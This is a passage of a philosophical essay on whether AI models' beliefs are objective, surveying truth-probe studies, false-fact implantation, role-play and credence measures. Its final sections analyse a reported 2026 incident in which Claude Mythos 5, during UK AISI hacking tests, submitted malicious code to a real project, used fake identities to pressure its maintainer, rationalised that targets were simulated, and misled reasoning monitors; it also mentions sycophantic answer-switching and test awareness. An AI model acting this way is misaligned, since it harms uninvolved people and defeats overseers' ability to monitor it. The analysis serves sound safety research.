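Farquhar and colleagues proved that any way of dividing the questions into two groups fits the training objective perfectly. For example, a probe could give 1 to "yes" and 0 to "no" when a question has an even number of words, and the reverse when it has an odd number. The two numbers always add up to 1 and the smaller one is always 0, so both terms of the objective are zero and no probe could do better. Yet this probe gives the wrong answer to "Are cats mammals?" because the question has three words.

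The proof shows that such probes exist but not that training will produce them, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments. They had the language model Chinchilla classify film reviews as positive or negative, after adding "Banana" to a random half of the texts and "Shed" to the rest. The probes' accuracy about the reviews fell to chance, 50 per cent. Many had learned to detect the added word, some perfectly. When the researchers inserted remarks such as "Alice thinks it is positive", the probes predicted Alice's opinion, though the researchers note that the probes might only have detected whether the word in her opinion matched the word in the answer.

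The failure here was in the method. A probe trained with correct labels still worked well, so the model had not lost the information about the reviews. If coherence were the only standard for belief, the division between "Banana" and "Shed" would qualify as well as the model's classification of the reviews, but adding accuracy as a standard favors the classification. The experiment with Alice raises a harder problem. Representing the opinions of many people and groups helps a model predict text from the internet, and those opinions may be coherent and largely accurate. The model also uses them to predict what these people will write. To tell the model's own beliefs from theirs, a researcher needs to know how each representation contributes to the model's own answers.

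### Probes that fail on "not"

Other probes learn from statements that people have labelled true or false. In an earlier study, Herrmann and Levinstein tested probes that Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had developed using sentences without negations. On common facts, adding sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France" reduced accuracy from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, even when the probes had been trained on some other negated sentences.

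Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, suspected that the result depended more on the language models than on the probes. They trained probes on plain statements and tested them on the negated versions, using Llama models of increasing ability. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, report that Bao and colleagues found that probes carried over well to simple logical variations and less well to harder sets of questions.

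Poulis and colleagues located the difficulty inside the network by training linear probes on every layer of four small models, concentrating on a Llama model with 32 layers. A linear probe finds a direction in the model's activity that separates true statements from false ones. They measured each probe by the chance that it scores a random true statement above a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 0 means the probe is always wrong. From the fourth layer onwards, probes trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" were nearly perfect on new statements of that kind. On statements like "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the same probes scored close to 0 between the fourth and tenth layers, and did well only from the middle layers onwards.

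A natural explanation is that the early layers carry information about whether the city and the country belong together, which they do in both true plain statements and false negated ones. If so, an early probe detects this association, which matches truth only in statements without negation. The early and later probes therefore measure different things and do not support conflicting views of what the model believes.

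The prompt also affects the result. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before a simple fact, the best direction in the early and middle layers was almost at right angles to the one they had found without the question. Differently worded questions produced similar directions. Taking in a sentence is different from judging it, so the two results may again be answers to different questions. M might form an occurrent judgement about the archive only when someone asks for one.

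The probes did poorly on statements that require counting, such as a claim about how many of five cities are in Germany. A probe trained on these statements scored 0.82, but one trained on lists of only two cities scored 0.57 on the longer lists. The model may have had no view of some totals, or a view in a form that a linear probe cannot read. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, argue that probes need a third category, "neither", for statements that a model's knowledge does not sufficiently support or contradict. They also found that common linear classifiers do not identify reliable directions for truth. The model's ignorance is the right explanation for the results on counting statements. Poulis and colleagues did not compare their probes with the model's own answers, which would be a good first step.

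### General and specialised directions

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, on truths of definition, empirical fact, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes trained on one of these domains generally worked well on the others, but they scored only about 0.55 on cases where the model had given in to a user.

To collect those cases, Ying and colleagues first asked the model a question from science or mathematics. They then asked it again, adding that the user favoured a certain answer and had, for example, a PhD in mathematics. They kept the cases where the model switched to the user's answer and compared them with cases where it did not.

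Ying and colleagues call the switch a lie because they take the first answer to show what the model believes. Ben could say that the model changed its mind, as a student might after hearing from a mathematician. His account explains why probes for falsehood missed these cases, since a sincere mistake need not produce the same activity in the model as a lie. But a probe trained on all the domains together did detect them, so something in the model's activity differs when it gives in. The difference might be knowledge that the answer is false, or only a trace of having switched. The researchers could look for evidence by giving the model a later task that depends on the answer but doesn't involve pleasing the user. Nobody yet has grounds for saying that the two accounts are equally good.

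They also found several directions that separated true from false statements in every domain, and others that worked only in one. Of Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions, the general directions do better on uniformity, but the specialised ones do better on use. Pushing the model's activity along a specialised direction made it more confident of correct answers relative to incorrect ones, while pushing it along a general direction made it slightly worse.

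If the four conditions are the whole standard and nothing determines their weights, it may be indeterminate which of these directions is the model's representation of truth. The model's beliefs need not be indeterminate as a result, because the choice matters only for statements that the two directions classify differently. Both a general direction and the one specialised in definitions should classify "A triangle has three sides" as true, so an interpreter can attribute that belief without choosing between them.

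### False facts trained into a model

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that when researchers train a model to hold a particular belief, they must then find out whether it has acquired that belief, and for that they need the same methods they would use for any other belief. Such experiments therefore don't provide known correct answers for checking the methods, but they do show where the methods disagree.

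Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried to make Llama 3.3 70B believe 24 falsehoods, such as that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F). For each falsehood, they wrote persuasive instructions and put the most effective version in the prompt. They also trained the model on 40,000 artificial documents written as if the falsehood were true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. A third technique, which edits particular parts of the network directly, mostly failed.

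They tested generality by giving the model tasks that involve the falsehood indirectly, such as writing software for an oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. They tested robustness by telling the model that its training had included something false and asking what it really believed, and by having another model argue with it. They also used two kinds of probe. The standard kind learned to separate ordinary true and false statements. The stricter kind, which they tested on a smaller model, learned from a mixture of genuine facts, implanted truths and implanted falsehoods, and had to identify falsehoods on subjects it had not seen. Leaving aside the most absurd falsehoods, the results were roughly these:

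| Test | Falsehood in the prompt | Falsehood in training documents |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model apply it in related tasks? | Usually | Usually |
| Does the model keep to it when challenged? | Often not | Usually |
| How does a standard probe classify it? | Mostly as true | Mostly as true |
| Does a stricter probe detect that it is false? | Yes | Yes, except for the most plausible falsehoods |

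When the falsehoods are in the prompt, the related tasks and the standard probe suggest that the model believes them, while the challenges suggest that it doesn't. Slocum and colleagues conclude that the model did not genuinely believe them. That may be right, but people also give up real beliefs when told they were misinformed. The challenges measure how firmly the model holds a belief as well as whether it has one, so the methods disagree partly because they measure different things.

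The stricter probe raises a similar doubt. Slocum and colleagues say that a probe's ability to distinguish implanted falsehoods from facts does not prove that the model disbelieves the falsehoods. Their artificial documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages did, and a probe could rely on traces of those words. A model may carry such traces and still believe what the documents said, just as a person may remember learning a fact from an odd book and still believe it.

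The more absurd falsehoods produced a conflict closer to Ann and Ben's. After training on documents about an inverse cube law of gravity, the model used that law to solve physics problems. But when the researchers asked it to criticise a text that stated the law, it could identify the law as false. People can agree on what the model does in each situation, and that its beliefs may vary with the task, yet disagree about whether it believes the law without qualification, because they have different standards for belief. Someone who thinks belief requires only using a proposition in calculation will say that it does, but someone who thinks belief also requires defending the proposition will disagree.

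### Playing Darwin

Behaviour and internal activity diverge more sharply in role-play. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play historical characters such as Charles Darwin and tested false claims that the characters would have accepted, such as that an invisible ether transmits light waves. A prompt was enough to make Llama 3.3 70B identify itself as the character every time, but it hardly changed how a truth probe scored these claims.

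Sturgeon and colleagues also trained the model in three ways. The first used 300 questions answered in character. The second, called Open Character Training, used a written description of the character's outlook and added training on the character's reflections about itself. The third used bad medical advice to produce emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in many other areas. On their probe scale, 0 is the average score of false statements and 1 is the average score of true ones.

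| Training | Rise in the probe's score for false claims | Claims defended when challenged | Claims used in later reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row covers different claims, including denials of historical atrocities, so it is only roughly comparable with the other rows. Even so, the measures rank the methods differently. The model with Open Character Training defended its claims slightly more often than the misaligned model, although its probe score rose less than half as much.

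The methods may disagree partly because they attribute beliefs to different things, since the character could believe in the ether while the network does not. But the model often withdrew a claim when challenged and went on speaking as the character. A convincing Darwin would not abandon the physics of his day because someone remarked that many experts disagreed, so the challenge does not cleanly measure the character's beliefs either.

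The probe and the challenge measure related things. The model trained on in-character answers defended about 7 per cent of claims when the probe's score was one standard deviation below average, and 27 per cent when it was one standard deviation above. The relation is weak, and Sturgeon and colleagues allow that their probe may track how coherent or likely a statement is. They use "belief" as shorthand for the combined results of the probes and the behavioural tests. Until someone establishes what the probe tracks, the remaining disagreement is better evidence that we don't understand the method than that the model's beliefs are indeterminate.

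### Believing a fact and going along with it

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to train one model to believe whatever appears between two special tags in its prompt. They trained small models on documents about many different falsehoods, with each document following a prompt that stated its falsehood, and then tested them with new falsehoods between the tags. They counted a response as showing belief only if the model acted on the falsehood and never mentioned the prompt as its source, even in its written reasoning. On simple questions, the rate of such responses was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 falsehoods and 0.86 after training on 10,000.

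The rate depends heavily on the second requirement, that the response not mention the prompt. In a smaller experiment, the original model acted on the falsehood in 30 per cent of its responses, but did so without mentioning the prompt in only 8 per cent. Both figures describe the same responses, so examining those responses further would not remove the difference. Choosing between the figures means choosing a standard, and the stricter one is not obviously better. A traveller who says "According to the timetable, the train leaves at nine" may well believe that it leaves at nine. But a model that writes "The provided facts state that gravity follows an inverse cube law" may only be treating the prompt as an instruction.

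Sutradhar and Roger then rewarded the model for acting on the falsehoods without mentioning their source. They acknowledge that this could teach it to keep quiet without changing how far it believes them, which makes the behavioural score harder to trust. They therefore used the Jacobian lens, a technique that shows which words the activity in the middle of a network tends to promote. A falsehood between the tags made words like "false" and "mistaken" more prominent in the original model, but not in the trained models. This is evidence against silent disbelief, but a model could also go along with a claim without considering whether it is true.

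In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) raise this kind of objection to probes in general. They use the philosopher Michael Bratman's distinction between believing a proposition and accepting it. Someone who accepts a proposition treats it as a sufficient basis for action, whether or not they believe it. A lawyer preparing a defence, for example, may accept that the client is innocent while doubting it. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same across practical contexts, whereas acceptance can change with what is at stake.

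Friedman and Duede argue that a proposition a model accepts can meet all the conditions that Herrmann and Levinstein set for belief. It can be true, cohere with other accepted propositions, occur in many domains and guide what the model writes. Finding the proposition is therefore not enough to identify the model's attitude toward it, as Chalmers warned.

Given this distinction, M may believe that the archive is a duplicate and still accept, when deciding whether to delete it, that it could be the only copy. Ann would then be right about M's belief, and Ben would have mistaken M's acceptance for belief. To test this, the engineers could vary the catalogue's reliability while keeping the archive's importance fixed, then do the reverse. The state that leads M to make the backup looks like acceptance if it depends only on the archive's importance, and like belief if it depends only on the catalogue's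 reliability.

The engineers could use probes in each of these conditions, so Friedman and Duede's objection counts more against testing probes in a single context than against probes in general. They themselves say that designing suitable data is a research task. The test might also be inconclusive. Some philosophers think that beliefs come in fragments and that different contexts activate different fragments. If they are right, variation between contexts is compatible with belief.

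At present this is a case of ignorance, because few researchers have run tests of this sort. If the tests showed that a state responds partly to evidence and partly to what is at stake, people might accept that result and still disagree about how much a state can vary and still count as a belief. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, mention the possibility that language models differ so much from familiar minds that there is no determinate fact about how our existing concepts apply to them. A mixed result would be a better reason to take that possibility seriously than the failure of today's probes to separate the two attitudes.

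### Three measures of confidence

Measures of credence can conflict in the same ways. Suppose Ann and Ben try to measure M's credence that the archive is a duplicate, with these results:

- They ask for a one-word answer, and the network gives "yes" a probability of 0.9.
- They ask M how confident it is, and it writes "75 per cent".
- They have M reason about the question and answer it 20 times, and it answers "yes" 12 times, a share of 0.6.

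The first and third results may describe M in different conditions. If M always answered in one word, the share of "yes" answers over many samples would approach the probability of "yes", because a program draws each answer according to the network's probabilities. When M reasons first, the two measures can differ, because M may write something different each time and this can change its answer. So 0.9 is the probability of "yes" before M has reasoned, and 0.6 is the share of "yes" answers across 20 samples in which M reasoned first.

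Agreement between samples also depends on a setting called the temperature, which controls how strongly the program favours likely words. Suppose the only possible answers are "yes", with probability q, and "no". At temperature T, the program chooses "yes" with probability

q^(1/T) / (q^(1/T) + (1 − q)^(1/T)).

If q is 0.6, the level of agreement is 0.6 at temperature 1 and about 0.69 at temperature 0.5, and it approaches 1 as the temperature approaches 0. The engineers can change the temperature without changing the network, so the level of agreement cannot be M's credence at every setting.

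M's stated confidence is also a piece of text that might come out differently next time. For people, economists have a way to encourage honest numbers, which Herrmann and Levinstein describe. A person who announces a credence of x in some proposition receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if it is true and 1 − x² dollars if it is false. If the person's actual credence is p, the expected payment works out as

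1 − p(1 − p) − (x − p)².

Only the last term depends on x, and the expected payment is highest when x equals p. Someone with a credence of 0.75 who announces 0.9 can expect to lose about two cents by exaggerating. Since M may not care about money, engineers could use the formula as a reward in training. But this training would change M, and it would favour numbers that match how often M is right, whether or not those numbers guide what M does with files.

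A measure of credence is well calibrated if its numbers match how often the statements are true, so that, for example, about 70 per cent of the statements it assigns 0.7 are true. Poulis and colleagues cite work from 2023 which found that truth probes sometimes disagree with a model's outputs and are often better calibrated when the outputs are uncertain. This is a stronger reason to use the probe to judge whether a statement is true than to treat the probe's number as the model's credence, because a network can contain accurate information that does not affect what it does.

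Researchers can also check a measure for coherence. If M writes "75 per cent" both when asked whether the archive is a duplicate and when asked whether it is not, its statements do not express a single set of probabilities. Wording alone can change the numbers, so researchers often average over several versions of a question. When Sutradhar and Roger asked how likely their models were to call something real rather than fictional, they averaged over three wordings and three system prompts.

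Most conflicts between these measures therefore arise because they measure different things or because one of them does not measure what it is meant to measure. Sometimes a difference in standards remains. If a statement counts as true for M only when M's credence in it is at least 0.7, the first two results put the statement that the archive is a duplicate above the threshold, and the third puts it in Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's "neither" category. Every number from 0.6 to 0.9 might also explain M's choices equally well, as in the numerical example, but these three results do not test that.

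### Several explanations of one network

Understanding every step of a network's processing might resolve these conflicts if only one explanation fit. Maxime Méloux and colleagues (2025) tested whether such an explanation would be unique in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They trained very small networks on simple logical tasks so that they could search systematically through the possible explanations. One way to find an explanation is to identify a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces its behaviour, and then interpret what the circuit does. Another is to start from an algorithm and look for states in the network that carry it out.

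Both approaches produced several answers. More than one circuit reproduced a network's behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms matched the network's causal structure, and the same algorithm could match different parts of the network.

Suppose a network has to answer "yes" when exactly one of two files is open. It could check whether at least one file is open and whether both are. Or it could check whether only the first is open and whether only the second is. Both procedures always give the right answer. If researchers find states in the network that fit each procedure, two accounts of how the network works pass the same tests.

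This is closer to a tie under one standard than anything in the experiments on belief, because the researchers had complete access to the networks and the rival explanations met the same criteria. But those criteria may be incomplete. A further requirement, such as covering every part of the network that affects the output, might exclude some of the rivals or combine them into one account.

Two equally good explanations of a model's processing can also agree about what it believes. The two procedures for checking the files both lead to the conclusion that exactly one file is open, just as two people can add the same figures in a different order and believe the same sum. The result would bear on M's beliefs if one explanation of M's processing included the step "Another copy of this archive exists" and an equally good one replaced it with "Another file has the same name". If believing that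 the archive is a duplicate consists in the first of these steps, M would have that belief on one explanation and not on the other. Méloux and colleagues show that tiny networks can have multiple equally good explanations, but nobody supposes that those networks have beliefs. Nobody has yet produced two equally good explanations that differ over a belief of a large language model.

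## What each thesis leaves of the objectivity of belief

Suppose someone did find two equally good interpretations of M that differ over whether it believes the archive is a duplicate. Many people would conclude that M's beliefs are not objective. Whether they are right depends on what "objective" means, and people use the word in at least four senses:

- Independence: the matter does not depend on what anyone thinks about it.
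- Invariance: the matter is the same from every point of view.
- Error: people can be wrong about it, even when they feel sure.
- Agreement: competent judges who have the evidence would reach the same answer.

The height of a mountain is objective in all four senses, but many things are objective in only some of them. The value of a banknote depends on what people think, but a tourist can be wrong about it and bankers agree on it. Whether the salt is to the left of the pepper doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, but the answer changes with where one sits. The number of fish in the Atlantic at noon yesterday is independent and invariant, although competent biologists may never agree on it. Fodor and Lepore are talking about independence when they remark that only a megalomaniac would make the existence of mountains depend on his own ability to talk about them.

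### How the theses score

Let p again be the proposition that the archive is a duplicate. Each thesis treats some statements about M as more objective than others:

| Thesis and statement | Independence | Invariance | Error | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden fact: "M believes p" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not guaranteed |
| Indeterminacy: an attribution shared by all admissible interpretations | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
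| Indeterminacy: a disputed attribution | There is no truth to be independent | No | Only the mistake of asserting or denying it | Only that it is unsettled |
| Relativity: "M believes p by Ann's standards" | Of her verdict, not of her standards | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Relativity: "M believes p" | Of verdicts, not of standards | No | By the standards that apply | Only among people whose standards give the same result |

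If it is indeterminate whether M believes p, the attributions that every admissible interpretation shares are still as objective as anything else about M. Where Ann's and Ben's figures both give M a credence of 0.25, an engineer who puts it at 0.6 is wrong. The tie between the interpretations is also objective. So how much objectivity remains depends on how much the admissible interpretations share. If they differ only about one archive, the indeterminacy does not affect M's other beliefs.

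On Curry's view, whether M has a belief depends on Ann's standards, much as whether a driver was speeding depends on the limit legislators set and not on what the police officer thinks. Relativity therefore gives up less objectivity than indeterminacy in one respect, since Ben can check whether M meets Ann's standards. But it gives up more in another, since it leaves no single answer about any of M's beliefs, including those on which Ann and Ben agree.

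### The comparison with simultaneity

Facts can be both relative and objective. In special relativity, for example, whether two distant events happen at the same time depends on the observer's motion.

Suppose two lamps stand 4 light-seconds apart, a light-second being the distance light travels in one second. A technician at rest beside the first lamp finds that both flash at time 0. A pilot flies past at 0.6 times the speed of light, in the direction from the first lamp to the second. If we measure distance in light-seconds and speed as a fraction of the speed of light, the rule for converting the technician's position x and time t into the pilot's x' and t' is

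t' = (t − vx) / √(1 − v²)

x' = (x − vt) / √(1 − v²).

Here v is 0.6, so the square root is 0.8. The first flash has position 0 and time 0 for both observers. For the second flash, t' = (0 − 2.4)/0.8 = −3 and x' = 4/0.8 = 5. Relative to the pilot, the second lamp flashed 3 seconds before the first, and the flashes were 5 light-seconds apart.

The two observers disagree about both the time and the distance between the flashes. But if each squares the distance and subtracts the square of the time, the technician gets 16 − 0 and the pilot gets 25 − 9, which both equal 16. This quantity is the same for every observer in steady motion. Such observers also agree on the order of any two events when a light signal could travel from one to the other, which is why none of them sees an effect come before its cause.

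Simultaneity is therefore not invariant, but it is objective in the other three senses. The pilot's opinion doesn't affect it, and instruments in an empty spacecraft would record the same times. A pilot who forgets to allow for light's travel time will get the order of the flashes wrong, even relative to the spacecraft. Both observers can accept both results, because each can calculate what the other should find.

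### Whether interpretations have a conversion rule

The numerical example does have a conversion rule, since a formula turns Ben's figures into Ann's. It also leaves more unchanged than M's order of preference. Take the desirabilities of "duplicate, space freed", "duplicate", the tautology and "not a duplicate", and call them u1, u2, u3 and u4. Then calculate

(u1 − u3)(u2 − u4) / [(u2 − u3)(u1 − u4)].

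Ben's figures are 2, 1, 0 and −1, which give (2 × 2)/(1 × 3), or 4/3. Ann's are 1, 2/3, 0 and −2, which give (1 × 8/3)/(2/3 × 3), also 4/3. Every conversion the formula allows preserves this number, which mathematicians call a cross-ratio. Like the physicist's 16, it is a property of what is being described rather than of one particular description.

But nothing in the example corresponds to the pilot's motion. The pilot's speed is a fact about the pilot, and it determines which measurements are correct relative to the spacecraft. The number c = 0.5, which converts Ben's figures into Ann's, is not a fact about Ann, since she and Ben apply the same standard. The comparison with physics supports the objectivity of what the two sets of figures share, but not of the disputed credence.

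Their original dispute has the opposite problem. Ann and Ben do have different standards, but no formula converts one verdict into the other. Suppose Ann's test is that M should call the archive a duplicate in at least 90 of 100 phrasings of the question, and Ben's is that M should delete it without a backup in at least 90 of 100 trials. M scores 96 on Ann's test and 0 on Ben's. Another assistant could score 96 on Ann's and 100 on Ben's, so knowing Ann's result is not enough to work out Ben's.

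They can get around this problem by going back to M. Anyone who has the full record of M's dispositions and knows both tests can work out both results. The record then has the same role that events have in physics. This is more practical for a language model than for a person, because the engineers can rerun M as often as they like. But it works only if people can state their standards, and Mölder thinks no explicit rule captures how we apply the word "belief".

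The comparison with special relativity is weakest on which points of view count. Special relativity specifies the whole range of observers in steady motion and treats them equally because the laws of physics take the same form for all of them. Nobody has specified the range of acceptable standards for attributing belief, or found a comparable reason to treat those standards equally. Physics shows that relative facts can be fully objective, but a relativist about belief still has to argue that facts about belief are among them.

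### Whether relational facts are too cheap

A critic may reply that facts about what a system believes by a given standard are trivial, because for any system and any proposition, someone can invent a standard by which the system believes it. For example, if the standard is that a device believes whatever is printed on its case, a toaster labelled "Made in Portugal" believes that it was made in Portugal. If M's believing p is only a fact of this kind, it is hardly worth calling objective.

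The objection is fair against the claim that M believes p by *some* standard, since that is true of every system and we learn nothing about M from it. But the objection fails once the standard is fixed. M passed Ann's test but could have failed it, and it failed Ben's. Neither engineer could change these scores by arguing.

The critic can then say that only M's dispositions are objective, which nobody doubted, and that the word "belief" only adds a label. But a standard for belief is more than a label if people already rely on it to predict what a system will do or to decide how far to trust it. A speed limit, similarly, adds only a comparison to a car's speed, yet drivers adjust to the limit and courts enforce it. This reply answers the charge of triviality, but it does not restore a single answer about what M believes. It also applies only to standards that were in use before the dispute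 arose, because an investigator who picks a standard after seeing the results can make nearly any belief attribution come out true.

### The UK AI Security Institute incident

That danger is practical, because investigators have begun to publish reports about what AI systems believed. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, was testing how well AI models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, could break into computer systems. Mythos 5's task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that AISI had deliberately left internet access on and that Anthropic's usual safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations.

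In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined the worst of these runs for AISI. Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project whose maintainer was not involved in the test, and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. During the run, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas" and said they were simulated.

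In August, AISI's researchers were not yet sure "to what extent" Mythos 5 "believed it was in a fictional test scenario", according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). To find out more, Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the run without internet access. On long tasks, a model's earlier work is periodically condensed into a summary, from which the model continues. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the code and made up to 16 edits to it, stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the internet was real. They then either let Mythos 5 continue while another program simulated the results of its actions, or asked it a direct question.

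| Change to the summary | What Mythos 5 did or answered |
|---|---|
| About four edits | When asked, it usually said the attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise |
| All 16 edits | It continued the attack in all 25 replays |
| All 16 edits and a section telling it not to attack | It continued in 3 of 25 replays |

The researchers also asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real. They collected 15 types of bad argument from the models' answers, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. The most common, which appeared in 90 per cent of Mythos 5's answers, was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human developers keep such a file. In the replays with 16 edits, the researchers repeated a question about the maintainer after every step, and Mythos 5 was more likely to answer "simulated" the longer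 it had been working. Järviniemi and colleagues think this points to "motivated reasoning", in which the model reaches whatever conclusion allows it to finish the task.

According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of Anthropic's own replays from early points, but in only 13 per cent after Anthropic edited the model's earlier reasoning to note that real people might be harmed. In replays that started in the middle of the attack or later, Mythos 5 stopped on its own in 2 per cent of cases, and in 5 per cent when edits showed that the developers were real. Anthropic suggested that this reflected a kind of "momentum".

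### What the disagreement is about

In the original run in July, Mythos 5 had none of the information added in the edited replays, and in replays with few or no edits it usually did not say that the attack would harm a real person. So its words and actions in the original run do not clearly conflict. The case for saying that it believed the target was real rests on the evidence it had seen and on how one-sided its arguments were.

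The conflict appears in the replays with many edits, where Mythos 5 says that the attack would harm a real person and then carries it out. Ann, who goes by what a system says when asked, would say that Mythos 5 believes the target is real but cares more about finishing the task. Ben, who goes by what a system does, would say that Mythos 5 acts on the assumption that the target is part of the exercise, and that the question prompts a fresh judgement that has no effect on the task. Both can explain why an instruction not to attack had much more effect than information about the maintainer. Ann can say that Mythos 5 gives more weight to instructions than to strangers, and Ben that it takes the instruction to mark the limits of the exercise.

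The evidence does not yet show that the competing accounts fit equally well, because some of the conflict between what the models said and did depends on the wording of the question. Several other models continued the attack after saying it would harm a real person, but for three of them the conflict nearly disappeared when Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real. Mythos 5 showed the conflict with both questions. Evidence from a model's activations could also favour one account. In its September 2026 assessment of other incidents, Anthropic examined the activations of Mythos 5 during a similar attack and found weak signs that the model's statements sometimes conflicted with its internal state or were more confident than that state. Stronger results of this kind about the AISI run might show whether information that the maintainer was real was affecting Mythos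 5's behaviour during the attack.

### Three readings of one sentence

Suppose an investigator writes of one of these replays, "It believed the target was real." What this asserts, and what the investigator ought to add, depends on which thesis is true:

| Thesis | What the sentence asserts | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden fact | Mythos 5 had this belief, whether or not anyone can establish it | How likely this is, on what evidence, and what would change the estimate |
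| Indeterminacy | Every admissible interpretation attributes this belief to Mythos 5 | What the interpretations share, where they differ, and why they seem to tie |
| Relativity | Mythos 5 met the standard of the investigator or of whoever assesses the report | The standard used, and the results by other standards that readers may hold |

On the relative reading, Mythos 5 believed by Ann's standard that the target was real, but did not believe it by Ben's. The choice of standard can change the figures a lot. In a separate set of simulated exercises, Järviniemi and colleagues looked for signs that models had recognised that they were being tested for alignment, meaning whether they act as their developers intend. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in its reasoning in 2 per cent of runs. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, 45 per cent of its answers said it was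 such a test. A journalist could use the second figure to report that Mythos 5 "knew it was being tested", or the first to report that it had no idea. The question may also have given Mythos 5 a thought it did not have before, in which case both figures could be right, one for during the exercise and the other for afterwards.

Anthropic has already had to withdraw a claim of this type. In July 2026 it stated that Claude models in three other incidents seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. In September it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". This correction fits the view that there is a hidden fact about what the models believed and that their words were poor evidence of it. If belief is relative to a standard, and the standard in July was what the models said, the original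 claim may have been true by that standard, and Anthropic's mistake was not stating the standard. If it is indeterminate what the models believed, better evidence would not have established the claim.

Since nobody knows which thesis is true of Mythos 5, the safest report is one that a defender of any of them could accept. An investigator could write, for example, "In replays where the summary stated that the maintainer was a real person, Mythos 5 said so when asked, but continued the attack." Leaving out the word "believed" loses very little here. Investigators can still attribute a belief, provided they name the evidence or standard they used and chose it before seeing the results.

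### Prediction, dishonesty and responsibility

People can learn most of what they want to know about the incident without settling what Mythos 5 believed. The rates in the replays are facts about its dispositions, and they support predictions about similar tasks under all three theses. The theses differ on how to extend the rates to new tasks. If there is a hidden fact about what the model believed, finding it could help, because a model that knows its target is real and proceeds anyway may need different training from one that persuades itself the target is not real. If two interpretations fit all of the model's dispositions equally well, choosing between them would not improve any prediction. If belief is relative, the most useful standard depends on what one wants to predict, as with M.

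Beliefs about being tested make prediction harder. Newer Anthropic models attacked much less often in AISI's exercises, but they also mentioned much more often that they might be in an alignment test. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic suggests that better training may have helped, while AISI cannot rule out that the models were cautious because they recognised a test. Researchers could investigate this without using the word "belief" by checking whether the attack rate rises when the signs of a test are removed.

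Dishonesty does involve belief, since lying is roughly saying something you believe is false to make someone else believe it. Bot Mutiny reports that Mythos 5 wrote to the maintainers as if it were a human user, then used a second invented identity to vouch for its own code. Since it had set up that identity itself, it is hard to think of an admissible interpretation on which it believed the account belonged to an independent person. It also had no reason to invent the identity except to deceive the maintainers. So "Mythos 5 tried to deceive the maintainers" is true on any plausible interpretation, and by both Ann's and Ben's standards.

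"Mythos 5 knowingly deceived a real person", by contrast, attributes the disputed belief to the model. On Ben's account, the model was closer to bluffing a character in a game. AISI's wording avoids this difficulty. Its statement, quoted by Pinsent Masons, described "deception of this severity that was targeted at a real person", which is accurate as long as the target was real. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". That judgement also stands if the severity lies in what the maintainers were exposed to. If it is about the model's character, it depends partly on whom the model believed it was deceiving.

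It is much less certain whether Mythos 5 was also being dishonest when it wrote that the maintainers were simulated, because that depends only on the disputed belief. But its arguments were invalid whether or not it was sincere, and they can mislead people and programs that monitor it. In the September assessment, Anthropic found that monitors that read a model's reasoning would have missed an earlier attack by Mythos 5, because the reasoning persuaded them that the environment was simulated.

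Judgements of responsibility likewise differ in how much they depend on the disputed belief. The claim that Mythos 5 knowingly put a real person at risk requires attributing that belief to it. Interpretations that disagree about the belief may still agree on the weaker claim that Mythos 5 gave some credence to the target's being real. The still weaker claim that it failed to respond to evidence requires no particular belief. Anthropic's use of "recklessness" requires none either, since it means a tendency to keep trying to solve a task even when this could lead to harm. Lawyers usually call a person reckless only if the person was aware of a risk. Even awareness is often hard to show, since the model's reasoning mentioned harm to real people or systems in 11 to 57 per cent of the replays that continued the attack, depending on the model.

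None of these claims is enough to justify blaming Mythos 5, which would also require showing that it can deserve blame. The responsibility of the people involved is easier to assess. Anthropic trained the model, and AISI chose to leave the internet connected and the safeguards off. AISI acknowledged that its design choices had partly enabled the behaviour. What each organisation should have foreseen depends on what its staff knew about Mythos 5's dispositions before the test. They could have known a lot about these dispositions without deciding what the model believes.
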